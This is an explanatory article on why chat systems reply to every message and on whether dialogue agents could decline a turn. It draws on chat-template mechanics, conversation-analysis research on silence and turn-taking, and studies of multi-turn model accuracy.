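# Dialogue agents that can decline to take a conversational turn

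## Why chat systems answer every message

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people by text or speech. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples, and all three run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. The person and the agent take turns, starting with the person, until the person leaves. A turn is one message, or one stretch of talk before another party speaks.

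People in conversation sometimes let a remark pass, or wait while a friend tries to remember a name. Most dialogue agents can't do this because their developers have given them an always-answer design, in which every user message triggers a reply. An agent declines a turn when it has the chance to speak but produces no message and stays in the conversation.

Chat systems can end up answering every message without anyone deliberately choosing that design. The behavior comes partly from the software around the model and partly from how developers train the model. The easiest way to distinguish the two is to follow one message through the system.

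### From a message to a reply

A chat application keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each tagged with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. When the user sends a message, the application adds it to the list and usually sends the whole list to the server that runs the model. The interface that developers use to call Claude is stateless, according to Anthropic's *working with messages*, so the server keeps nothing from one call to the next.

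A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a chat's list of messages must first be converted into one. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, describes how this is done. A template joins the messages and inserts control tokens to mark where each one starts and who it is from. Two models built on the same base can use different markers, and a developer who supplies the wrong ones gets much worse output. Even with this formatting, the model is only continuing a sequence of tokens.

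The template's last step adds a marker after the user's message that opens an assistant message, and leaves that message unfinished. This step matters for silence because whatever the model generates in the unfinished message, called the assistant slot, counts as the assistant's words. Hugging Face warns that without the marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, though some models, including Llama, don't need the marker. Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline opens the slot by default. OpenAI's library for its own chat format has a function that prepares a conversation "for completion", and in the published example the developer passes it "assistant" as the next role.

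The model then fills the slot one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again with that token added to the sequence. Generation stops when the software picks the end-of-turn token, which is also in the vocabulary. The application then removes the markers and displays whatever text remains.

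A turn-based chat model is idle after it replies. Thinking Machines, an AI company that builds an alternative to this design, points out in *Interaction Models* that such a model perceives nothing the user does until the user has finished typing or speaking. So the model gets one opportunity to respond to each message, immediately after the user presses send, and cannot wait a minute before speaking.

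### What makes the reply compulsory

The serving loop, the training examples, and the ratings that developers later use to refine the model all push it to answer every message.

The serving loop, the application code that calls the model once for each message, does not require the model to say anything to the user. It does require each call to produce at least one token. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) describes this constraint for agents in group chats, where the model must emit some output at every turn, even when it should keep quiet. But that one token could be the end-of-turn token, which would make the reply empty. The loop usually has no code for handling an empty reply.

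The training examples contribute more to the habit of answering every message. A chat model starts out as a base model, trained on a huge body of text of all kinds. Developers then train it further, or fine-tune it, on conversations in the chat format. Hugging Face's guide illustrates the format with a user who asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger and an assistant message that reads "The sun." Anthropic says its models are trained to operate on alternating user and assistant turns. A model trained on enough such pairs learns both how to answer and that an answer comes next. Nama and colleagues criticize training for aiming at the best possible response to a prompt, which assumes that some response is always warranted.

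The large companies do not publish their training conversations, so nobody outside can count the empty replies in them. The nearest count covers very short replies in counselling. Qi (2026), in *When Less Is More*, searched seven collections of counselling dialogues for what counsellors call minimal responses, such as "uh-huh", "I see", or a brief "that sounds difficult", which show attention and let the client go on. In the three collections gathered from people, these responses made up between 4% and 21% of the counsellor's turns. In the four that language models wrote, Qi's method found 74 among more than 900,000 turns, or about one in 12,000.

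The gap also appears in the models' behaviour. Qi had models write the next turn at several hundred points where a human counsellor had given a minimal response. SoulChat2.0 and MindChat, two Chinese counselling models trained on synthetic dialogues, gave a minimal response in 0% and 0.35% of cases. A Chinese model trained on human counselling data gave one in about 13% of cases, and a Japanese model trained on such data in about 83%. Training on human data therefore does not guarantee frequent minimal responses, but the models whose training data contained almost none rarely produced them.

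In a later stage of training, people or another language model score candidate replies, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This can favour silence only if silence is among the candidates and the scoring standard allows it to score well. Qi's study shows how poorly even minimal replies can score. Two language models graded replies on a standard from earlier research, which awards up to 2 points for comprehensiveness, 3 each for professionalism and authenticity, and 1 for safety, for a maximum average of 2.25. In Chinese, GPT-5.4's ordinary replies averaged 2.23, and none were minimal. When Qi told the model to prefer a minimal response while the client was still expressing something, 97% of its replies were minimal and the average fell to 0.41. The human counsellors' replies scored 0.46.

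The same judges also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how likely each reply was to interrupt the client. The long replies scored 3.62 and the short ones 0.10. So the judges could detect this harm when Qi asked about it, but the quality standard didn't include it. Qi used these scores only to evaluate models, and a short reply like "uh-huh" is still a message. Even so, an empty reply could hardly score higher than a short one on comprehensiveness, so a developer who used this standard as a training reward would reward the model for talking.

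### The empty reply

An empty reply, or empty completion, occurs when the first token is the end-of-turn token. This is mathematically possible, and software that searches for the single most likely text, instead of sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities, is known for producing it. *MAP’s not dead yet* (2023) lists empty outputs among the familiar failures of such searches, along with excessive repetition. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a particular reply of 100 tokens, each with a 50% chance, has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. An immediate stop can therefore be more likely than any other single reply and still almost never happen under sampling, because there are so many other possible replies. Most systems use sampling because searching for the most likely text fails in these ways.

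*The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), a post on a personal blog, measures the probability that a chat model's first token is end-of-turn, which would end its reply immediately. For two small Google models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-3-1b-it, this probability was typically around 1 or 2 in ten billion. The post tests 60 prompts: 20 ordinary questions, 20 demands for silence such as "Say nothing", and 20 edge cases. All but six left the probability at practically zero. The most effective, "Your response should be empty", raised it to 0.58%. A more elaborate demand for an output with no characters later raised it to 3.34% on the larger model, but the model printed a line break instead.

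The post describes two further tests of what prevents the model from staying silent. When the author raised the raw score of the end-of-turn token, the model immediately returned an empty reply, so no hidden rule was blocking it. The author also fine-tuned the smaller model on nine requests for silence paired with empty replies. That model then responded to 38 of the 60 prompts with immediate silence and still answered all 20 ordinary questions. The obstacle was therefore easy to reduce, at least for a model of this size and for users who ask for silence outright. The post's explanation, that no chat model has ever seen an empty reply in training, is consistent with these results, but the author calls it guaranteed without having inspected any training data.

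The claim may also be too strong for larger models. Claude sometimes returns an empty reply without being asked to. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes replies of two or three tokens with no content and a stop reason (the label recording why generation ended) of "end_turn", which means normal completion. This happens mostly after the application passes back a tool result, which is the output of a program the model called, such as a calculator. If a developer regularly adds user text after each result, the conversation history shows the user speaking at that point every time, and the model ends its turn to fit the pattern.

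Anthropic presents empty replies as something to prevent. It advises developers to remove the extra text and, if empty replies persist, to add a new user message reading "Please continue". Sending the same conversation again does not help, because the model has already treated its turn as complete.

Others treat an empty reply as a fault. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty response.text*, a user of the coding tools Roo and Cline quotes the error they display: "The language model did not provide any assistant messages." The message then points to a possible problem with the interface or the model's output. Academic scoring can also treat empty replies as failures. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on teaching models which of several conflicting instructions to follow,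 counts an empty string against the model's main score and separately tracks it as "did not answer". This is reasonable for that test because every item called for an answer.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, comes closer to distinguishing between kinds of empty reply. It waives the charge for a reply with no tokens, but only if the reason for stopping is blank or an error. It would still bill for an empty reply from a model that ended its turn normally. But the reason for stopping is a poor guide to whether the silence was appropriate. *Gemini 2.5 returns empty response despite finish reason = STOP*, another forum post, describes empty replies that were marked as ending normally, which the user wanted fixed.

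A third possible cause of a blank screen is Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that check for policy violations and can halt a reply partway. The interface then returns the stop reason "refusal" but, according to Anthropic's *handle streaming refusals*, no refusal message, so the developer has to supply one. If the developer forgets, the user may see nothing and be unable to tell whether the reply was blocked, the system crashed, or the agent was letting them think.

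### "Hold on, let me think"

A user in the middle of planning a trip writes: "Hold on, let me think." An agent could respond in at least six ways.

| Response | What the user sees | Is it a turn? | Can the user carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful reply | "Of course! While you think, here are five things to consider about the route…" | Yes | Yes |
| One-word acknowledgement | "Okay." | Yes | Yes |
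| Refusal | "I can't wait. Please send your question now." | Yes | Yes |
| Abstention | "I can't tell whether you want an answer yet." | Yes | Yes |
| Declined turn | No new message | No | Yes |
| Ended conversation | A notice that this chat is closed | The notice may be one | Not in this chat |

The helpful reply adds content or offers assistance. It would probably score best on a standard like the one Qi tested, but it gives the user five things to read when they have asked for a pause. The acknowledgement only confirms that the message arrived. In speech, a listener can say "okay" while the other person keeps talking, as a backchannel, a short sign of listening that doesn't claim the turn to speak. In a chat window, "okay" is a full message and goes into the history like any other.

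When an agent refuses, it tells the user that it will not do what they asked, which in this case was to wait. When it abstains, it says that it does not know or cannot tell. Both put words on the screen, so both are turns, although researchers sometimes call abstention "silence". *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), for instance, is about training models to print "No Answer" when a question about dates and times has no correct answer. Nama and colleagues point out that abstention depends on the model's knowledge, whereas an agent in a conversation may have something useful to say, perhaps about our trip planner's route, and still do better to keep it back.

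An agent that declines a turn sends nothing but remains available. If the user comes back two minutes later with "Right, the coast road", the agent answers as usual. Ending the conversation also stops the agent's replies, but it prevents the user from sending another message in that chat, which is a far more drastic response to someone who only wanted to think.

It is debatable whether declining is the best of the six options here. "Okay." takes the user almost no effort to read and shows that the system is working. A declined turn looks like a failure unless the application gives some other sign that the message got through.

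Voice systems inherited the same structure. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that OpenAI's earlier voice systems handled each turn as a separate block of audio. The language model started only after a small turn detector, or endpointer, signaled that the user had finished. If a user says "hold on, let me think" and then pauses, an endpointer can treat the pause as the end of the turn.

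## What silence does in human conversation

A two-second silence in a conversation can mean very different things depending on what came just before it. Listeners interpret these silences constantly, mostly without noticing. The best evidence on how they do this comes from conversation analysis, a field that grew out of sociology in the late 1960s. Its researchers transcribe recordings of ordinary talk, marking breaths and timing silences to the tenth of a second.

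### Who may speak next

Most later research on turn-taking has tested or built on *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974). Sacks and his colleagues wanted a small set of rules that would produce the patterns they heard in recorded conversations: one person usually talks at a time, speakers change with very little gap or overlap, and nobody fixes the order or length of the turns in advance.

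A speaker builds a turn out of units, each of which may be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. Listeners can usually tell from the first part of a unit roughly what it will take to finish it, so they can see the end coming. The point where the unit could be complete is a transition-relevance place, where another speaker may start. Having the turn entitles a speaker to one unit. At the end of it, three rules apply in order:

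1. If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, for instance by asking them a question, that person has both the right and the obligation to speak.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. This is self-selection.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue.

If the speaker does continue, all three rules apply again at the next transition-relevance place, and so on until somebody else takes over.

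The ordering keeps gaps short even if no one is trying to. A speaker who wants to choose who talks next has to do it before the first possible end of the turn, because after that anyone can come in. A listener who wants to come in has to do so at that point, before the speaker carries on. Sacks and colleagues cite an older result from the psychologists Matarazzo and Wiens, who found that in two-person talk, the silence before the other person replies is shorter on average than the silence before the same speaker resumes. The ordering may explain this difference, because it gives the listener the first chance to speak.

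Only the first rule obliges anyone to speak. The other two only permit it, and there is no fourth rule for choosing a speaker when everyone stays silent. People are therefore free to say nothing at any transition-relevance place where nobody has selected them. Sacks and colleagues give this as the reason that talk can stop and start again.

A listener risks less by staying silent when fewer people are present. In a two-person conversation, a listener who passes up a chance to speak is sure of another, since nobody else can take it. With three or more people, somebody may step in and hand the turn to someone else, so anyone who wants to speak has to take the first opening. Holding back is therefore least risky in a one-to-one chat, which makes it a little odd that the standard one-to-one chat system never does it.

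Under these rules, an always-answer design treats every user message as a case of rule 1: the user has selected the agent, so the agent must speak. This is right for most questions to a chatbot. Even between people, however, a question does not always select the next speaker. In one of the recordings, Jim asks a group whether any of them has read "that story about Walter Mitty". He singles out nobody, and the two people who answer select themselves. The always-answer design is much less suited to "Hold on, let me think", because the user is claiming the next stretch of the conversation for themselves. Researchers have since turned the same rules into tests for speech models.

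Sacks and colleagues did not claim that all talk works this way. In debates, ceremonies and interviews, the participants settle some of the order or content of turns beforehand. In an interview, for example, questions alternate with answers. By that comparison, a conversation with a chat system works like an interview in which the user is always the interviewer, whatever the topic.

### Pause, gap and lapse

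Suppose Ana and Ben are planning a drive and both fall silent for two seconds. If Ana has just asked Ben whether he wants the coast road, she has selected him to speak next, so the silence is attributed to him. Sacks and colleagues call it a pause before his turn. If she has just said "The coast road is prettier", she has selected nobody, and the silence is a gap, which both tend to keep short. If she has broken off at "The coast road is, um", the silence is a pause within her turn, and Ben should not speak at first.

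A gap between turns can also grow into a lapse in the conversation. This happens when Ben could start speaking and Ana could continue, but neither does, even after repeated chances. A silence after Ana asks Ben a question isn't properly a lapse, however long it lasts, because Ben still owes the next turn.

People sometimes settle which kind of silence it was only afterwards. If Ana ends the gap by adding "and there's that café", the silence now lies within her turn, and the gap has become a pause. This is awkward for any system that has to classify a silence while it is still going on, since the deciding fact may be something the user has not yet said. (Researchers who time conversations use "gap" more loosely, for any silence between one person's turn and another's, including the one before an answer. The figures below follow that usage.)

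Lapses in conversation can be long and comfortable. In a transcript that Sacks and colleagues print, two people at home talk in bursts about shoes, hiking boots and a weekend. After fourteen seconds of silence, one of them says that the other's sweater is very nice, without apologising for the silence or asking what is wrong. The other replies "mm huh", and then neither speaks for a minute and a half.

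Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings* (1973), describe people such as household members in a living room, employees who share an office, and passengers in a car as being in a "continuing state of incipient talk". When they fall silent, no one in particular is responsible for the silence, and it doesn't end the conversation. They don't greet each other when talk resumes or say goodbye when it stops. The sociologist Elliott Hoey, who later studied lapses in recorded English conversation, found that people treat them in different ways. Sometimes the talk has run its course and they turn to something else, sometimes they let a silence develop without concern, and sometimes they treat the absence of talk as conspicuous and somebody hurries to fill it.

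A chat window left open all afternoon is arguably more like a shared office than a telephone call, because the user leaves and returns without a greeting. If so, silence would be the normal state, broken by occasional messages. Chat systems stay quiet for as long as the user does, but they reply to every remark, however idle.

### When a reply is due

If Ana says hello and Ben says nothing, both of them know that a greeting in return is missing. Ben is also not singing or quoting a train timetable, but nobody would say that these things are missing, because Ana's hello didn't call for them.

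*Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (Schegloff, 1968) introduced the concept of conditional relevance. A second item is conditionally relevant on a first if the first makes it expectable. If the second item comes, people take it as a response to the first, and if it doesn't, it is "officially absent", in Schegloff's phrase. Conversation analysts also call this a noticeable absence.

Pairs of actions linked in this way are called adjacency pairs. Examples are a question and its answer, a greeting and its return, and an offer and its acceptance or refusal. Schegloff and Sacks's rule is that once a speaker has recognisably produced the first part, that speaker should stop, and another should start and supply a second part of the matching type. Producing a first part is therefore one of the main ways to select the next speaker under rule 1.

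Schegloff arrived at conditional relevance through one exceptional telephone call. In all the other police calls he recorded, the person who picked up the phone spoke first. In this one, the police rang a number and somebody lifted the receiver but said nothing for a second. The caller said "Hello", and only then did the other person say "American Red Cross". Schegloff explained this by treating the ringing as a summons, like calling someone's name. The second of silence left the summons unanswered, which gave the caller grounds to repeat it by speaking first. The caller's "Hello" was in effect another ring.

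A summons needs an answer right away, but a person can answer a question after a long silence, or even after other talk, and still be heard as answering it. Schegloff also noticed that people stop repeating an unanswered summons and draw a conclusion from the silence. His impression was that they try three to five times at most.

People who get no reply usually conclude first that nobody is there. A caller whose phone call goes unanswered, for example, normally says that no one is home, not that the people at home chose not to answer. When the other person is plainly present and awake, the silence suggests something worse, that they are sulking or snubbing the speaker. People can therefore insult someone by deliberately not answering.

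Schegloff argues that nobody can "naively choose" not to answer. In an example he made up, one person asks whether the other is angry, because the other didn't answer when called. The other says that they hadn't heard. By giving a different reason for the silence, the second person concedes that it needed one. Schegloff contrasts this with an exchange he had observed, in which a wife took her husband's playing with his hair as a sign that he was thinking. The husband could reply that it didn't mean anything, but someone who has ignored a question can't say that about their silence.

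Sometimes a questioner reacts to a silence before the other person has answered. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, reprint a short recorded exchange that Anita Pomerantz made well known in 1984. One speaker asks whether some place has a good cook, and 1.7 seconds pass without a reply. The same speaker then asks, "Nothing special?" The other says no, and explains that everybody takes turns. The first question favoured a yes, but the questioner apparently took the silence to mean that no yes was coming, and reworded the question so that "no" would agree with it.

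Schegloff and Sacks quote a story from one of their recordings that shows how specific a meaning people can find in a silence. A man was arranging a visit by telephone, and his hosts, who were paying for his room, had agreed to book it. He asked them to book one for his parents too. There was "a deep silence" at the other end, and he added that his parents would pay for themselves, though nobody had mentioned money. He took the silence as his hosts' objection, but went on talking as though he had only paused partway through his own request.

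### How long people wait

Gaps between turns in conversation are normally much shorter than these. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) used video recordings of informal conversation in ten languages from around the world to measure the time between the end of a yes-or-no question and the start of the response. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a later overview, gives the overall average as 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469.

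The same factors sped up responses across the languages. Answers that confirmed what the question proposed came faster than those that didn't. People also responded faster when the questioner was looking at them, and when they nodded or shook their heads rather than only spoke.

Yes-or-no questions are probably typical of turn changes in their timing. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* cites a study of Dutch conversation that found no significant difference in timing between question-answer pairs and a random sample of turn changes. The paper puts the most common gap at 100 to 300 milliseconds. A study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld found a shorter average of 59 milliseconds, according to the review *Human turn-taking development*. Sign languages have similar timing, although they are visual rather than vocal. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*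 gives their most common response time as about 200 milliseconds.

These gaps are too short for people to wait for silence before working out what to say. Finding and preparing a single word takes at least 600 milliseconds, and a sentence from scratch takes well over a second. Listeners must therefore start preparing while the other person is still talking, which they can do because they can predict when a unit will end. Because gaps are normally so short, an extra half second is noticeable.

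Gail Jefferson, who co-wrote the 1974 rules, proposed in 1989 that conversation has a standard maximum silence of about one second, after which people tend to act to end it. Her observation was preliminary, but it fits several of the cases above. The caller to the Red Cross gave up after one second, and the questioner who asked about the cook gave up after 1.7 seconds.

The one-second limit does not hold in every language. In recordings of speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, about half of all silences lasted longer than 0.9 seconds. A separate analysis of 62 question-and-answer pairs from the same recordings found an average gap of 0.75 seconds, more than one and a half times the Danish figure. *Expanded transition spaces* reports both results but warns against comparing them directly with those of the ten-language study, which used different methods. It still says the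 findings broadly support Stivers and colleagues' conclusion that people everywhere avoid overlap and keep silences short, with modest differences in tempo. Stivers and colleagues argue that people are so sensitive to tempo that a difference of a fraction of a second can make another culture's way of talking seem fundamentally different.

Silences can differ between cultures in meaning as well as length, even though the basic system of turn-taking may be close to universal. The anthropologist Keith Basso described in 1970 how the Western Apache of Arizona kept silent in situations where many English speakers would feel bound to talk. They might say little to someone they had just met, and courting couples could sit together for long periods without speaking. Parents whose children had come home after a long absence waited for the children to talk first. People also kept quiet when someone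 was berating them, and in the company of mourners or of a person undergoing a curing ceremony. Basso argued that in each case people were unsure how they stood with the other person or what that person might do. An outsider could easily have mistaken their silence for hostility or lack of interest.

### Why a late reply sounds like a no

Conversation analysts call a response preferred if it goes along with the action before it, as accepting an invitation does, and dispreferred if it doesn't. The terms describe social norms, not what anyone privately wants. Someone who doesn't want to go to a party may still find it easier to accept the invitation than to decline it.

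Kendrick and Torreira illustrate the difference with the field's standard example, two invitations from one telephone call. When Rose suggests that Bea visit her sometime, Bea accepts before Rose has finished speaking. When Rose invites her for coffee that same morning, Bea takes a breath and says "Well that's awfully sweet of you" before saying she doesn't think she can make it. She then explains that she has to stay near the phone because she is running an advertisement in the paper.

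A silence before the reply can serve the same purpose, because it gives the other person time to retreat. Judy Davidson found that people who make an invitation, offer or request often respond to silence with a new version that is easier to accept or to turn down. The same thing happens with plain questions. In one of Kendrick and Torreira's recordings, a man asks whether a friend is going to drive in, hears nothing for half a second, and adds "Or not." After another half second the friend says no, which doesn't contradict the questioner because he has already suggested that answer himself.

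A delay before agreeing to a request can make a speaker seem less willing. Kendrick and Torreira describe an experiment by Roberts, Francis and Morgan, published in 2006, in which people listened to simulated phone calls where one speaker asked a favour and the other agreed. The experimenters set the gap before the agreement at 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. Participants rated the second speaker's willingness on a six-point scale, and the ratings fell as the gap grew.

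It is less clear that delay reliably signals refusal. In one sample of 219 yes-or-no questions, affirmative answers came after 75 milliseconds on average and negative ones after about 400. But a few very late refusals could produce that difference even if most refusals came as promptly as acceptances. To check this, Kendrick and Torreira searched 185 recorded phone calls for requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions, and timed 195 responses, 123 preferred and 72 dispreferred. They counted a response as dispreferred if it contained no acceptance, so that group included counter-proposals and a bare "you're sweet".

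Within the range of timings that held most of the responses, dispreferred ones began slightly earlier than preferred ones, contrary to the theory's prediction. This was partly because people often drew a breath before refusing, sometimes while the other person was still speaking. The predicted delay appeared only among the slowest responses. About 11 dispreferred responses (15.3%) and about 5 preferred ones (4.1%) came after 750 milliseconds of silence. Roughly two-thirds of the responses after a silence that long were therefore dispreferred, compared with 37% of all responses, and the remaining third were acceptances.

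The first sounds of the reply were more informative. A response that began with "well" had a 78% chance of being dispreferred, compared with 21% for one that began without "well", "um" or an audible breath. Kendrick and Torreira also separated what a response did from how the speaker phrased it. After gaps of more than 300 milliseconds, an unqualified yes was less likely, and hedging or qualification was more likely whether the answer was yes or no. A short delay may therefore indicate a qualified yes as readily as a refusal.

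The study may understate the effect of silence because of the cases it excluded. Kendrick and Torreira left out 33 sequences, some because another exchange came between the request and the response, and others because the first speaker had added something, such as "or not", after a silence. In the latter, silence had the most effect, since the first speaker acted on it before any reply came. The field has not settled the matter either. *Revisiting Preference Organization in Context* (2020) starts from timing findings that don't fit the standard account, and argues for studying narrower classes of question in more context.

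Together, these studies suggest that people infer more from a delay than they should. Listeners gave lower ratings as gaps grew, apparently from 600 milliseconds onwards, but in real calls gaps of that length came before both acceptances and refusals. Listeners would bring the same habit to an agent's pauses, whatever caused them.

### How conversations end

The turn-taking rules include no way to end a conversation. Every turn reaches a place where somebody may speak next, so in principle a conversation could go on forever. Schegloff and Sacks asked how two people together reach a point where one finishes, the other says nothing, and neither takes this as someone's silence. If one person simply stopped talking, the other would hear a silence within the conversation and look for the anger or pique behind it.

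People end a conversation with an adjacency pair, usually two goodbyes. The first speaker proposes to end the conversation, and the second shows that they have understood and agree. After that, neither has to take another turn. One goodbye is not enough, and a person who says it and hangs up without leaving time for a reply comes across as angry or brusque.

Speakers also have to prepare for the first goodbye, typically with a turn that consists only of "Well..." or "OK", spoken with falling pitch. Schegloff and Sacks call this a possible pre-closing. The speaker uses the turn to pass, indicating that they have nothing to add for now and leaving the other person free to bring up anything not yet mentioned. If the other person has nothing to add either, they pass in return with another "OK", and the goodbyes can follow. If they do have something, the conversation may take off again. In one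 85-page transcript of a two-person conversation, the first possible pre-closing comes on page 20.

This counts somewhat against the silent agent, because people who want to pass often say a word or two to show it. That favours answering "Hold on, let me think" with a plain "Okay." But the same analysis also shows that an always-answer agent cannot let the second goodbye be the last. A user who answers its farewell with "thanks, you too" gets another message, and can end the exchange only by leaving a message unanswered, which would seem brusque between people.

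### Silence that carries a message

Linguists and philosophers have also studied silence through pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than their words literally say. The philosopher Paul Grice used "implicature" for something a speaker communicates without stating it. If someone asks whether a restaurant is good and hears that the chairs are comfortable, they can infer that the food is probably not very good. A person who says nothing can sometimes communicate in the same way, and the philosopher Anna Klieber describes such silences as silent implicatures. The linguist Michal Ephratt calls silence eloquent when a person chooses it to communicate, unlike an ordinary pause or mere quiet. Dennis Kurzon, also a linguist, distinguishes people who intentionally keep silent from those who cannot bring themselves to speak.

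These accounts roughly agree that a silence carries a message only if the silent person could have spoken and others expected them to. If you ask a friend whether your talk went well and they merely look at the floor, you conclude that it didn't. If their mouth is full of bread, you wait for them to answer. You learn nothing from the silence of a stranger across the room, because nobody expected them to give an opinion. The requirement that others expect speech is close to Schegloff's conditional relevance. Conversation analysts mostly take the ability to speak for granted, because the people in their recordings can all talk.

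An always-answer agent fails the first condition for the opposite reason. It can speak but cannot choose to stay silent, so it cannot mean anything by silence. When the screen stays blank after a message, people can sensibly conclude that something has broken, as users on Google's developer forum did when they got empty replies.

An agent that must always reply also conveys less when it speaks. When a friend who might have let a remark pass says "that sounds hard", part of the comfort comes from the friend's choice to say it. When a system says the same words because it had to say something, the user learns only which words it produced. Giving an agent the option to decline a turn would therefore change how much its ordinary replies convey, even in conversations where it never uses the option.

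When a party can choose to stay silent, people will read meaning into its silence, whether or not any was intended. Experiments with machines are needed to establish how people interpret a machine's silence, but the findings on human conversation indicate that the risk of misreading is greatest after a direct question. An answer is due then, and the user will look for a reason if none comes. After "let me think", or a remark that doesn't call on anyone to reply, no answer is due, so the same silence may go unnoticed.

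This evidence comes overwhelmingly from speech, so it may apply much less to typed messages. Schegloff, Sacks, and Kendrick and Torreira worked mainly or heavily from telephone calls, where the parties share every second of silence and can hear each other breathe. Someone who sends a typed message usually cannot tell whether the recipient is composing a reply or has put the phone away. A half-second delay means nothing in writing, and a ten-minute delay may mean nothing either. Timing can still matter in text, however. *Dispreferred responses when texting* (Rendle-Short, 2015) examines delayed refusals of invitations and requests in text messages.

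Chatbot conversations are unusual, even among typed exchanges, because the replies come so regularly. If a friend takes an hour to answer one text and a minute to answer the next, it is hard to tell when a reply is overdue. But after a chatbot has answered forty messages in a row, each within seconds, the user expects the next reply within seconds too.

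## What a compulsory reply does to model behaviour

A system that has to answer every message could easily start to answer before the user has finished, guess when it doesn't know, keep talking after a goodbye, or get stuck in a loop with another agent. Researchers have observed all four habits, but it is much less clear that the compulsory reply causes them. Training could be responsible, or the aims of the company selling the product. With nearly all chat models, the software opens an assistant message after each user message, so this alone can't explain any habit that is common in some models and rare in others.

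### Answering too early

Suppose someone wants to know how long Jay will need to make enough snowballs for a fight. They say in separate messages that he can make 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the last message will probably say three.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made this problem and about 600 others by cutting complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including school maths, writing code and querying databases, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces were spread over several messages. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as bullet points, the models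 kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording alone does not explain the drop.

For maths and code, Laban and colleagues also sorted the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score was 30.9 out of 100 when it did so in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison wasn't possible for the other four tasks, because the models usually attempted an answer straight away.

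The link between answering early and doing worse is only a correlation, and some problems may both lead to early attempts and be harder to solve. But the simulation did not directly penalise wrong attempts. The conversation continued after a wrong attempt and ended in success as soon as any attempt was right. Models that answered early therefore had more chances to succeed and still did worse.

One likely reason is that a model's replies go into the conversation history, which it reads again before each new reply. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (November 2026) tests this by taking recorded conversations, deleting everything the model wrote before the last user message, and having the model write the final reply again. On problems that GPT-5-mini had mostly failed, this raised accuracy from 60% to 85% in maths and from 15.8% to 73.7% in code, though some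 of those problems would have gone better on any second try. On a complete set of 107 database tasks, not chosen for difficulty, GPT-5.4-mini improved from 56.1% to 69.2%.

Deleting the model's earlier replies comes close to testing silence, because the model writes its final answer as though it had said nothing before. However, the simulated user had already seen those replies and could adapt to them. Deletion can also remove information that an agent would still have if it had said nothing to the user, such as the results of diagnostic checks. In simulated technical-support calls, three models solved between 68% and 79% of cases with the full history, but none without their own messages, which held those results. They repeated the checks until they ran out of steps.

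Most earlier replies seem to do little harm. The same paper took 111 model-written passages from 30 conversations and reran the ending of each conversation with and without each passage. On average, removing a passage made almost no difference to accuracy. Removing 16 of them raised or lowered accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, compared with about nine expected by chance. An agent might therefore gain most of the benefit by withholding a few bad replies, if it could tell which ones they were.

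Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found the same kind of damage in real conversations. In one, a user who had received code for UMAP, a data-visualisation method, asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. An automated judge found problems of this sort in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. For the three most common types, 96 cases in all, the researchers replaced the model's earlier messages with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the reply. The judge no longer found the problem in any of them. Some of the problems might have disappeared on a second try anyway, but the result suggests that the content of the earlier replies matters more than the length of the history.

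Newer models still have trouble with information that comes in pieces. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave 414 tasks to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Accuracy averaged 91.7% when the whole task came in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several. Adding two clarifying questions from the user, which changed nothing about the task, lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points.

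The loss depended heavily on the task. With the same reply slot, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93% on code but from 94% to 43% on databases. Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the database tasks. This makes explanations based on any one model's training less convincing and suggests that the tasks or their scoring account for part of the drop.

Some of the confusion arises even when the model has not yet replied. Chen and colleagues put a complete task into one message and added a proposed change that the user immediately rejected. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

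Training can reduce the problem even if the model still replies to every message. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write its intermediate replies more as it would have if it couldn't see its earlier ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, accuracy on tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while accuracy on tasks given all at once stayed within 2.3 points of its previous level.

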